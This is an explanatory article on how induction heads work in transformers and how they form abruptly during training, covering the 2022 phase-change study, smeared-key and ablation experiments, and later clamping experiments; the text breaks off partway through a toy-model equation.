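# How induction heads form in training, and what their history explains about in-context learning

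## Induction heads, in-context learning and two ways of explaining a mechanism

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It helps the model predict text that repeats. If a text contains the name "Marie Curie" and "Marie" comes up again, an induction head attends to what followed "Marie" the first time and makes the model more likely to predict "Curie" next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described and named the component in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), after analyzing some very small transformers. Induction heads are one mechanism of in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier material in its prompt to predict or perform better, with no change to its weights.

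Induction heads form abruptly, early in training. Researchers have followed this process closely and intervened in it, so there is direct evidence about where induction heads come from. No such evidence exists for most other mechanisms inside language models.

### Tokens, loss and training

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The name "Ralph" may form a single token with the space before it, but at the start of a paragraph it splits into "R" and "alph". At every position in a text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, the right answer is the token that actually comes next in the text.

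The loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and its unit is the nat. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69 nats, and an even guess among 50,000 tokens gives 10.8. Even a fall of 0.4 nats means that the probability of the right token has gone up by a factor of about 1.5.

A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, and they start out random. In each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and an algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Any rule about repetition that the model learns comes from a very long series of these shifts, rather than from someone writing it into the weights. Researchers can study how the model changes by comparing checkpoints, which are copies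 of the weights saved at different stages of training.

### How an attention head works

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. The vector begins as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer adds something to it. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Most transformers also have MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Elhage and colleagues left the MLPs out of most of their models to make the analysis tractable.

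At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the position's vector by three separate matrices of learned weights. Queries and keys determine where the head attends. The head multiplies the query at the current position by the key at an earlier one, entry by entry, and adds up the products. In the standard formula, given in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it then divides the sum by a constant that depends on the number of entries in each query and key vector. This gives a score for that pair of positions. The softmax function turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

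Suppose one position has a score of 4 and four others have a score of 0. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the five exponentials add up to 58.6. The first position receives 54.6/58.6, or about 93%, of the attention, and each of the others receives about 1.7%.

The same score gives a position a much smaller share of the attention in a longer text. With 499 other positions at 0 instead of four, a score of 4 would get only about 10% of the attention, and the head would need a score of about 8.8 to get back to 93%. A head that must pick out one position among hundreds therefore needs a large gap between the scores of matching and non-matching positions.

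Values determine what the head carries forward. The head averages the values of all the positions, weighted by attention, passes the result through one more matrix and adds it to the vector at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stressed that where the head reads from is separable from what it does with what it reads. Different weights govern the two, so researchers can study them separately, for instance by recording a model's attention in one run and holding it fixed in a second.

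### The induction circuit, step by step

A model reads the text "violet lamp seven river violet", with each word as one token, and has to predict what comes next. Nothing in ordinary English favours "lamp", so the only reason to expect it is that it followed the first "violet".

The mechanism uses two attention heads in different layers. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes the identity of that earlier token into the current position. The vector at "lamp" then encodes both "lamp" and the fact that the previous token was "violet".

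In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, "violet". It forms its keys from what the previous-token head has written. The query therefore matches the key at "lamp", the position whose predecessor was "violet". With a score of 4 for a match and 0 for everything else, the attention comes out as in the calculation above:

| Position | Token | Preceding token, as recorded by the first head | Score | Share of attention |
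|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | violet | none | 0 | 1.7% |
| 2 | lamp | violet | 4 | 93.2% |
| 3 | seven | lamp | 0 | 1.7% |
| 4 | river | seven | 0 | 1.7% |
| 5 | violet (current) | river | 0 | 1.7% |

The value at position 2 encodes which token is there. The induction head writes this value into the current position in a form that raises the model's output score for "lamp", making it more likely as the next token. The previous-token head and the induction head together form the induction circuit.

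Each key describes the preceding token, so a search for "violet" finds the token after the first "violet", which is the one to copy. Without this shift by one place, the head would match the current token directly with earlier tokens, find the first "violet" itself and copy it, predicting "violet violet".

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens, repeated three times. This is a hard test because the model can't rely on what it has learned about which words usually go together. The induction heads still attended to the right places. When the current token had not appeared before, they attended mostly to a special token at the start of the text and contributed almost nothing. A head's attention must add up to 1, so it has to go somewhere even when there is no match.

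Trained heads can be less simple than the one in the example. If "violet" had appeared twice before, followed by a different token each time, a head that scored both matches at 4 would split its attention between them. Elhage and colleagues also found two-layer models in which a first-layer head attended a little further back than the previous token, presumably so that later heads could match on a longer stretch of text. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to represent this longer matching, no matter how many preceding tokens have to agree.

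*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, uses "induction head" more loosely, for a whole network that completes the pattern, and notes that the task has several variants. Distinguishing the head from the circuit matters when tracing how they form, because the circuit's two heads may develop at different times.

### Why a standard transformer needs two attention layers

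In the first layer of a standard transformer, the attention score between two positions depends only on the tokens at those positions and on the positions themselves. The right continuation of "violet lamp seven river violet" is "lamp", while the right continuation of "seven lamp violet river violet" is "river". In both texts, "lamp" is second, "river" is fourth and the current "violet" is fifth, so a first-layer head gives "lamp" the same score in both, and likewise "river". The tokens before "lamp" and "river" differ between the texts, but the first-layer keys for "lamp" and "river" contain no information about those preceding tokens.

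In principle, a one-layer model could get around this by bringing all the earlier tokens, with their positions, into the last position and sorting them out there. This may be feasible for a short text, but the space it needs grows with the length of the text. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that no one-layer model can do the task with substantially less space.

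Their proof uses a two-player game. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has the position of one of them. He must name that bit after a single message from Alice. Since Alice does not know which bit Bob needs, her message must be at least k bits long. The two of them then build a text in which Alice's bits alternate with markers chosen by Bob. He puts a question mark before the bit he needs and a 0 before every other bit, and the text ends with another question mark. The correct induction answer at the end is the bit that followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob needs.

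If a one-layer transformer could always give that answer, Alice and Bob could use it to solve their problem. Each head's output is a weighted average, and the sums used to compute it split into a part over Alice's positions and a part over Bob's, so Alice only has to send her part. The length of her message is proportional to the number of heads times the length of their vectors times the number of bits of precision. That product must therefore be at least proportional to k, and so to the length of the text. A two-layer transformer can do the task with a fixed number of heads, vectors of fixed length, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of the text length.

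The theorem covers only networks that solve the task exactly on every input, so it does not predict what a one-layer model will learn from ordinary text. Elhage and colleagues studied such models directly and found that most of the heads did a cruder form of copying (10 of 12 in one model, by their measure). Such a head raises the probability of a token that has already occurred, but only where general statistics make that token plausible. It cannot take into account how the token was used earlier in the text.

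The method also produces characteristic errors. A single head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

A one-layer transformer lacks keys that contain information about the preceding token. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) built a modified transformer in which each key is an adjustable mixture of the key at its own position and the key one position earlier. This lets even a single layer express the induction rule. A standard transformer has to learn the previous-token head before the induction head, or at least alongside it.

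### Recognising an induction head by what it does

Elhage and colleagues could work out the circuit from the weights because their models were tiny. This is much harder in larger models, which have many layers and MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and if its output makes the attended token more likely.

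The prefix-matching score measures the first property. The researchers drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most common and the rarest, repeated the sequence four times and put a start token in front. For each repeated token, they recorded how much attention the head gave to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats, then averaged the result over ten sequences. A head that put all its attention on the right token would score close to 1 on a sequence with a single repeat. A head that spread its attention evenly over the text would score a few hundredths.

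The score measures where a head attends but not what it copies, for which Olsson and colleagues used a separate copying score. It is also continuous, with no natural threshold for calling a head an induction head, although a distinct group of heads scores well above chance. In the researchers' small models without MLPs, the behavioural scores agreed well with measures taken from the weights, which is some evidence that the test picks out the circuit described above. The link between the score and the circuit is weaker for large models, since another arrangement of parts might produce the same attention.

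Its main advantage is that it takes little compute. Anyone with a checkpoint can compute it for every head without knowing in advance which layer to examine, and can repeat the measurement throughout training.

### Two measures of in-context learning

Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for results from two different measurements. One is few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers when the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task. For example, a prompt might give "hot, cold; tall, short; early" and leave the model to supply "late". This usage goes back to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" showed that a model could translate or do arithmetic after seeing some examples in its prompt.

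Token-loss difference is a model's loss at the 50th token of ordinary text minus its loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. A higher value means that the model gains more from context. If the average loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4. Olsson and colleagues introduced this measure and acknowledged that their choice of positions was somewhat arbitrary. Their texts were 512 tokens long, so the 500th token is near the end, and by the 50th a reader can usually tell the language and type of document. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, so in those papers a more negative number means more in-context learning.

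Olsson and colleagues preferred this second measure because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, but they said that it also does not isolate any particular ability. A model can lower its loss late in a text by repeating names, keeping to the subject or continuing a list, and the measure combines all of these effects into one number.

A model can therefore improve on one measure with little change in the other, so evidence that induction heads drive one is not automatically evidence about the other. An induction head helps with every name that recurs in a long document, which raises the token-loss difference, but it cannot by itself supply "late" in the example above, because that word does not occur in the prompt. Conversely, a model might become much better at such tasks with little effect on its average loss, since worked examples of antonyms make up a tiny part of ordinary text. This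 kind of divergence does occur in trained models. Barez and colleagues report that function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate, come to dominate few-shot learning.

### Constitutive and origin explanation

The philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished two aspects of causal explanation in 1984. A constitutive explanation accounts for what a system does by its parts and how they work together now. For example, a heated balloon expands because the gas molecules inside it move faster and strike the walls with greater force (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Mechanisms in Science*). According to Carl Craver (2007), a part belongs in such an explanation, roughly, if changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole and setting the whole to work changes what the part does. The induction circuit gives a constitutive explanation of how a model comes to predict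 "lamp", and researchers can test whether the previous-token head belongs in it by ablating the head (switching it off) and seeing whether the prediction gets worse.

An origin explanation, which philosophers call etiological, accounts for a mechanism by the process that produced it. For the balloon, that process is the rise in temperature. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts looking back to earlier causes with looking within to component parts. An origin explanation of an induction head would identify what in the training data, the architecture and the course of learning led the weights to form this circuit. It need not trace every step. Smoking explains a case of lung cancer even to someone who cannot describe what happens in the cells. Similarly, a property of the training text might explain why induction heads form even if no one can yet follow the individual changes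 in the weights.

### Why the history is usually missing

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, has mostly sought constitutive explanations. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, use the induction head as their example of a causal mechanism between a model's input and its output. They add that under a stricter definition the head is only one component of an explanation, which would also have to cover how the model recognises a repeating pattern. Even that fuller explanation would describe the finished model and leave open how the induction head arose.

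Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers generally neglect training. Most studies of circuits examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, they usually do not know whether it also exists in the next larger version, in a model trained from a different random start, or earlier in the same training run.

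Part of the reason is that the final weights do not record how training reached them, so a history requires checkpoints saved during training, and preferably the training data as well. Barez and colleagues say systematic work became possible because of public collections such as Pythia, a family of language models released with intermediate checkpoints and trained on publicly available text. Induction heads are still unusually convenient to study, because they form early and appear in models small enough to retrain repeatedly under altered conditions. A researcher can also test for them at any checkpoint using only a string of random tokens.

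## The 2022 study that followed 34 language models through training

The study by Olsson and colleagues began after Chris Olah, one of its authors, noticed a bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model. He wanted to know which predictions changed most during the bump, and the changes mostly involved repeated text. The group then examined 34 models at successive stages of training and proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They called their evidence for this preliminary and indirect.

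### The models and their checkpoints

All 34 models were decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it. The study centered on twelve small models with one to six layers, half with MLPs and half without. Each had 12 attention heads per layer and was trained on about 10 billion tokens of web text, books and some computer code. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 50 training steps, or roughly every 50 million tokens, for a total of 200 per model.

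Six larger models came from Anthropic's other projects. They ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters (adjustable weights) to 40 layers and 13 billion. The remaining models were variations on the small ones. Some were trained only on books, and a few had an altered architecture or served as controls for that change.

The researchers had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each of the six larger models, saved at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on. Step 2,048 corresponds to 2.15 billion tokens, so the next checkpoint comes at 4.3 billion or later. Two events between those checkpoints look simultaneous even if they are a billion tokens apart. The small models allow much finer comparisons.

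At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the loss on the same 10,000 texts, computed the token-loss difference and gave every head a prefix-matching score. In the small models, they also ablated heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all. They trained each model only once, so the results do not show how much the timing would vary between random starts.

### What changes during the phase change

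In the models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference starts below 0.15 nats, then climbs to about 0.4 nats within a short stretch of training and stays there. Before the climb, the model typically gives the right token less than 16% more probability at position 500 than at position 50. Afterwards, it typically gives about 50% more.

Olsson and colleagues called this stretch the phase change, comparing it to ice melting, and placed it between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. For the large models, that is perhaps 1–2% of the way through. Before the phase change, predictions largely stop improving after about the 50th token of a text, whereas afterwards they keep improving well past that point.

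Induction heads appear in the same window, as the prefix-matching scores of some heads rise sharply. The loss curve normally flattens, because each additional billion tokens brings less improvement than the last, but during the phase change the loss briefly falls faster again. This is the bump that Olah had noticed. It is small, but the curve averages over every kind of prediction, so a change must affect a great many tokens to be visible in it, and a skill such as arithmetic would barely register.

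The researchers also compared what the models predicted. They picked one token from each of the 10,000 texts and recorded each model's loss on it at every checkpoint. Each checkpoint therefore has 10,000 loss values, which can be treated as a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. The researchers reduced this space to two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Each model traces a path on the resulting map as it trains, and the path turns abruptly at the phase change.

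One-layer models never form induction heads, their token-loss difference stays low, and neither the bump nor the turn appears. This fits the idea that induction heads caused the other changes, since a standard transformer needs two attention layers to form them. The researchers considered this weak evidence by itself, because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many other ways.

The opening of the first Harry Potter novel illustrates which predictions change. The name in "The Dursleys" recurs several times, and the models read the phrase as four tokens, the last of which is "leys". During the phase change, the models get much better at predicting "leys". The passage also contains "Mrs Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. The prediction of "Potter" gets worse, because the model now predicts that "Mrs" will be followed by "D", the first token of "Dursley".

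The error is more informative than the improvement, because many kinds of progress could help a model finish a familiar name, but few would make it worse at predicting "Potter". A mechanism that copies whatever followed the same word last time would do both. The researchers offered this passage only as an illustration and used the 10,000 tokens for a systematic comparison.

The timing of the phase change is less certain than the figure of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens suggests. In their technical details, Olsson and colleagues put it at about 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports induction heads emerging in runs of only 1 billion tokens, with the timing dependent on the length of the texts and the number of texts in each training step. The window is therefore not a fixed property of transformers.

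The earlier date also complicates one of the study's checks. Olsson and colleagues looked for a scheduled change in the training settings that could have set off the phase change, and concluded that there was none. But in the small models, the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the phase change came at 1 to 3 billion, so the two overlap. The rising learning rate can't be the whole cause, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and no phase change, but it may have influenced the timing. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues later investigated why the change is so abrupt in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024).

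### Moving the phase change with "smeared keys"

Induction heads and the gain from context could appear together because something else causes both. To test this, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form and checked whether the jump in token-loss difference moved as well.

In the altered architecture, each head mixes, or smears, every key with the one before it. The new key at position j is

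k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j and kⱼ₋₁ is the key one position earlier. Each head learns its own α during training, and the logistic function σ(α) = 1/(1 + e^(−α)) converts it into the share of the new key that comes from kⱼ, between 0 and 1. If α is 0, the new key is an equal mixture of kⱼ and kⱼ₋₁. If α is −3, about 95% of it comes from kⱼ₋₁.

In the text "violet lamp seven river violet", a head with a strongly negative α has a key at "lamp" that consists almost entirely of the key for "violet". At the second "violet", the head can match this key, attend to "lamp" and copy it, all without a previous-token head.

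If induction heads cause the jump, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change. Deeper models might go through it earlier than usual, since they no longer have to develop a previous-token head. If induction heads are only one of several major contributors, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

The researchers compared each smeared-key model with an ordinary model trained in exactly the same way. With one layer, only the smeared-key model went through the phase change. With two layers, both models went through it, but the smeared-key model did so earlier, and its induction heads also formed earlier. The paper says the effect holds for "two-layer and larger" models, although it presents smeared-key models with only one and two layers.

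The smeared-key experiment is better evidence of causation than the shared timing. But besides making induction heads easier to form, smeared keys give every head access to the preceding token, which would also help any other mechanism that uses this information. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence about the effect of access to the preceding token than about the effect of induction heads.

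Olsson and colleagues called induction heads the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain from context, but accepted that larger models might have further mechanisms or switch to different ones later in training. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) proposes a similar change to improve language models in practice. It mixes the values as well as the keys with those of the preceding position, so that models learn induction more easily.

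### Switching heads off

The ablations tested what the heads do in a model that already has them. For each test, Olsson and colleagues ran the model twice. In the first run, they recorded where every head attended. In the second, they replaced one head's output with zeros and forced all the heads to attend as they had in the first run. They then measured how much the token-loss difference changed.

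From the start of the phase change until the end of training, almost the entire token-loss difference in the small models without MLPs came from induction heads. Across the 10,000 sampled tokens, ablating an induction head tended to reverse the changes in loss that the phase change had caused.

Removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference. The researchers' explanation is that a model can predict some tokens from either its general knowledge of language or the context, so when an ablation damages the general knowledge, the context can contribute more. A larger token-loss difference therefore doesn't always mean a better model.

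Because the main ablations hold attention fixed, the induction head still attends to the right position after the researchers remove the previous-token head that normally guides it. These ablations therefore show the importance of the induction head, but they do not measure what the previous-token head contributes to the circuit. The researchers also ran ablations without fixing attention and reported them separately.

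In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the learned attention of previous-token and induction heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. He measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating each head these versions recovered. Perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact matches and to the first token) recovered about 65%, and allowing for matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, leaving roughly a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

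Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Without MLPs, a model's score for each possible next token is, apart from a rescaling, the sum of its heads' contributions and a term that depends only on the current token. All use of context must then come from the heads, so removing a head is a reasonable way to measure its share.

MLPs can combine the outputs of several heads in more complicated ways. An MLP might work with information from either of two heads, in which case removing one makes little difference and its importance is easy to miss. Removing a head can also disturb an MLP that doesn't really depend on it, which makes the head look more important than it is. The researchers therefore considered the ablations in models with MLPs only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism.

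The researchers could not explain some exceptions. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference from removing the others. The six-layer model without MLPs developed an unusual head in the second half of training. It was not an induction head, yet removing it also had an effect similar to reversing the phase change.

The study has no ablations for the six larger models. The compute needed for a full set grows quickly with model size, because a larger model has more heads to remove and each test takes more computation. The researchers estimate that a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 21 times as much. Later work ablated heads in larger models, including Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024).

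### The argument for large models

Literal copying could hardly account for most in-context learning in a large model, which can translate a sentence or sort words into categories it has just seen. Olsson and colleagues therefore hypothesized that large models contain heads that work in the same way but match approximately. Such a head finds something similar to the current token earlier in the text and predicts something similar to what followed it.

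"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes three induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model. One mainly copied names and phrases. Another helped with translation. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word of the translation. The third worked on lists in which each line contained two words and a number for their category, such as 1 for a month and a fruit or 2 for a colour and an animal. When the model had to supply the number for a new line, this head put about 65% of its attention on the right positions. Attention spread evenly over the earlier answers would have put about 25% there, because there were four categories.

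All three heads also passed the test on repeated random tokens, so they were induction heads by the study's definition. The translation head had a copying score of only 0.20, against 0.89 for the literal copier. The researchers guessed that later layers had to process its output further. These examples make the broader hypothesis plausible, but the researchers chose only a few, for their interesting behaviour. The examples do not show how much of the model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

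The rest of the argument relied on similarities between the large and small models. Both had the same jump in token-loss difference, formed induction heads at about the same time and followed similar paths on the two-dimensional map. Olsson and colleagues asked why, if the large models worked differently, none of the measurements showed any sign of it.

They also gave a possible answer. Larger models have more heads, so they can form more circuits in which heads in different layers work together. The phase change may be when a model first learns to combine layers this way. Many such circuits could then form at once, and in a large model the others might together contribute more to in-context learning than the induction heads do. The study had too few checkpoints to separate the induction heads from these other circuits by timing.

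The same behaviour can come from different circuits. In GPT-2, the researchers saw evidence of a second way to build an induction head. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on that position, and the induction head then attends to the token after it. Their own models handled positions differently from GPT-2, so they could not use this method.

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence for each group of models. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

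| Evidence | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes occur together in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablations | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Heads with abstract behaviour | None | None | Plausibility |
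| Analysis of the mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Extrapolation from small models | None | None | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The overall grade for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, was strong and causal for both groups of small models and medium for large models. Even the "weak" grade for smeared keys in large models seems generous, since the deepest smeared-key model had two layers.

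The correlational evidence is also weaker than one might expect from the number of models. All the small models except those trained only on books were trained on the same texts in the same order, so an unusual stretch of data could have affected them all at the same point in training. The book-trained models also went through the phase change, which makes them a useful check, but they too all shared a single data order.

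The evidence from outside Anthropic came only from finished models, so it could not show when induction heads had formed. Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the study's definition to publicly available models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Induction heads are therefore not unique to Anthropic's models.

### Why the gain from context is nearly the same at every size

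After the phase change, the token-loss difference is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters, and it barely changes with further training. This is surprising because almost everything else about language models improves with size and training.

Olsson and colleagues first checked whether the choice of the 50th and 500th tokens had produced the result. They compared the loss at the 8,192nd token, the last one their large models could take in, with the loss at several earlier positions. The differences between models remained small, and for some of these positions the smaller models gained slightly more from context than the larger ones.

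The large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.6 nats at the 50th token and 3.2 at the 500th, while a large model has 2.6 and 2.2. Both models have a token-loss difference of 0.4 nats, because the subtraction removes the advantage that the large model already had by the 50th token.

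*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), from which Olsson and colleagues took the idea of measuring loss by position, had reported a similar result. It found that larger models improve faster over the first tokens of a text, which suggests they can detect patterns from less context. Olsson and colleagues added that large models may also need less information from the context because they already know more about the world.

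This explains where the large models' advantage goes, but not why the remaining gain is so nearly equal. The same reduction is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting point. A model can make easy progress at first by memorising which tokens often follow each other, but predicting the rest requires more sophisticated methods. Larger models would then have to use context better just to keep the difference at 0.4, and it is unclear why the two effects should balance so closely. The researchers also raised the possibility that context provides information a model cannot easily get in other ways, in which case this part of the task would not become harder.

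Other mechanisms could take over part of in-context learning from induction heads later in training without visibly changing the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered their case for induction heads stronger at the time of the phase change than at the end of training.

### Claims about origin and present function

The statement that induction heads drive in-context learning covers two claims. The first is that the formation of induction heads caused the jump in token-loss difference during training. The shared timing and the smeared-key experiment bear on this claim. The second is that induction heads account for most in-context learning in a given trained model, which the ablations test.

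Barez and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey. They point out that ablating an induction head in a finished model shows only that the behaviour needs the head at that checkpoint. Testing whether the head's formation gave rise to the ability requires intervening on that formation, for example with smeared keys.

The claim that induction heads caused the jump in in-context learning is separate from the claim that finished models depend on them. Induction heads might have caused the jump and then become less important as other mechanisms developed, or they might have become essential only later, by taking over from another mechanism. In the small models without MLPs, the evidence supports both claims, since ablations at successive checkpoints show that induction heads account for nearly all in-context learning from the phase change onwards. The study provides no direct experimental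 support for either claim in the large models.

In both claims, induction heads explain in-context learning. The study has less evidence on why induction heads form. The smeared-key experiment identifies an architectural requirement, that keys have access to the preceding token, but the training text presumably matters too. In his comment on the paper, Lieberum reported that models readily learned induction on artificial data with contexts of only four tokens. He suspected that the minimum context length depends mainly on the data, particularly on how useful induction is for predicting it.

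## Why the change is sudden: small models trained with parts held fixed

Each training step changes a model's weights only slightly, yet induction heads form abruptly, after a period when the loss barely falls. A likely reason is that the two heads of the induction circuit are little use without each other. While both are weak, strengthening either one hardly lowers the loss, so training strengthens them slowly.

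Researchers cannot confirm this from checkpoints alone, because all the parts develop together in an ordinary run. Singh and colleagues therefore trained small transformers in which some parts of the circuit worked perfectly from the first step, and watched how the rest developed. The models were so small that an ordinary run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

### A task with shuffled labels

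The task uses Omniglot, a collection of hand-drawn characters. Each sequence contains two drawings, each followed by its label, and then a query drawing. The query shows the same character as one of the first two drawings, and the model has to give that character's label. In the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the right answer is 0.

The main experiments used 50 characters, with one drawing of each, and five labels. The labels were shuffled in every sequence, so character A might have label 0 in one sequence and 4 in the next. The model therefore had to look up A's label in the current sequence, because remembering it from earlier sequences did not help. A separate image network had already converted the drawings into vectors, so the transformer did not have to learn to recognise shapes. The transformer had two layers, with eight attention heads in each, and no MLPs.

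Accuracy first settled at about 50%. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%, so the model had learned to restrict itself to the two labels in the sequence, but it gave each a probability of about one half because it had not learned to choose between them. After a long plateau, accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%, and induction heads formed at the same time. The trained model also did well on 100 characters it had never seen and on pairs of labels that had never occurred together in training, so it had not simply memorised the 78,400 training sequences.

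### More heads than the task needs

All eight heads in the second layer came to attend more to the right label than to the wrong one, and Head 3 did so first and most strongly. Removing Head 3 from the trained model reduced accuracy only to about 98%, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. When the researchers removed every second-layer head except Head 3, accuracy was again about 98%. Head 3 could therefore nearly solve the task alone, but removing it had little effect because the other seven heads together could make up for its absence.

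Olsson and colleagues had ablated heads one at a time in their main tests, which can miss this kind of redundancy.

Singh and colleagues then trained the model eight times from the same random start, each time with a different second-layer head as the only one switched on. Every head learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly than the full set did, so the extra heads speed up learning but aren't necessary for it. Head 3 was the fastest on its own, which may be why it led in the full model. Head 1 was the second to form in the full model but among the slowest on its own, so the heads must affect one another's development. The researchers considered whether later heads form to correct the errors of earlier ones, and found evidence for and against this.

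The first layer was also redundant, with three previous-token heads that could each guide at least one of the strong induction heads. The other five first-layer heads helped with copying. Removing them while holding the second layer's attention fixed cut accuracy to 34%. Copying a label to the output was therefore a larger part of what the model had to learn than the usual description of the circuit suggests.

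### Clamping parts of the circuit

Clamping means fixing part of a model's internal activity at a chosen value throughout training. The researchers compared it to optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control particular nerve cells. Clamping shows how the presence of one part affects how the rest of the model learns, which ablating a finished model does not.

Singh and colleagues divided the circuit's work into five computations:

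1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. The same head writes that token's identity into the current position.
3. The second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the vectors.
4. The second-layer head matches the query with the right key.
5. The second-layer head copies the label it has found to the output.

They then clamped various combinations of these in a model that relied on Head 3:

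| What the researchers clamped | What the model still had to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention of one first-layer head | Everything else | Almost the same plateau and drop |
| All of the first layer's work | Matching and copying | Much sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
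| Copying | The first layer's work and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer's work and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| The first layer's work and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |

When the model had only matching or only copying left to learn, the loss fell in a smooth exponential curve, steepest at the beginning and with no plateau. With two of the parts still to learn, the plateau and the drop came back. The researchers concluded that three subcircuits interact to produce the phase change: the previous-token layer (computations 1 and 2), matching (reading queries and keys, and computation 4) and copying (reading values, and computation 5).

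Earlier explanations focused on the previous-token head and the matching step. The clamping experiments show that copying also contributes to the sudden change. They also show that attention to the previous token was not the main obstacle in this task, since building it in changed little.

The researchers clamped activations rather than weights because different networks can implement the same circuit with different weights. When they gave a new model the trained first layer of another, the new model learned much faster if both had started from the same random weights. Otherwise, its second layer first had to learn where the transferred layer stored its information.

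Some of the clamps do more than supply a missing part. The first-layer clamp gives the second layer the preceding tokens in a separate copy of the sequence, whereas an ordinary model has to separate them from the tokens at each position. The copying clamp rules out every label that is not in the sequence. Both make the remaining task easier, so the shorter drops are not an exact measure of one subcircuit's effect. None of the clamps left the previous-token layer as the only thing to learn, so the evidence that it would also develop smoothly on its own is indirect.

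In a further test, the researchers clamped Head 3's attention at various strengths. With perfect attention to the right label, the loss fell smoothly. As they weakened the preference for the right label, the loss fell more slowly, and with no preference at all the usual plateau returned. When they forced the head to attend only to the wrong label, the loss fell smoothly again. The model had instead learned to copy both labels and then subtract the wrong one. Training can evidently use any reliable signal about which label is right, even one that always points to the wrong label.

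### Why a product of slow parts gives a plateau and then a drop

Singh and colleagues illustrated their explanation with a toy model, extending one that Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris had published in 2022. In its simplest form, three numbers a, b and c represent the strengths of the three subcircuits, and the circuit works only as well as their product. The target is a product of 1, and the loss is

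L = ½(1 − abc)²

Each number moves downhill at a speed proportional to the slope of the loss. For a, this gives

da/dt = (1 − abc) × bc

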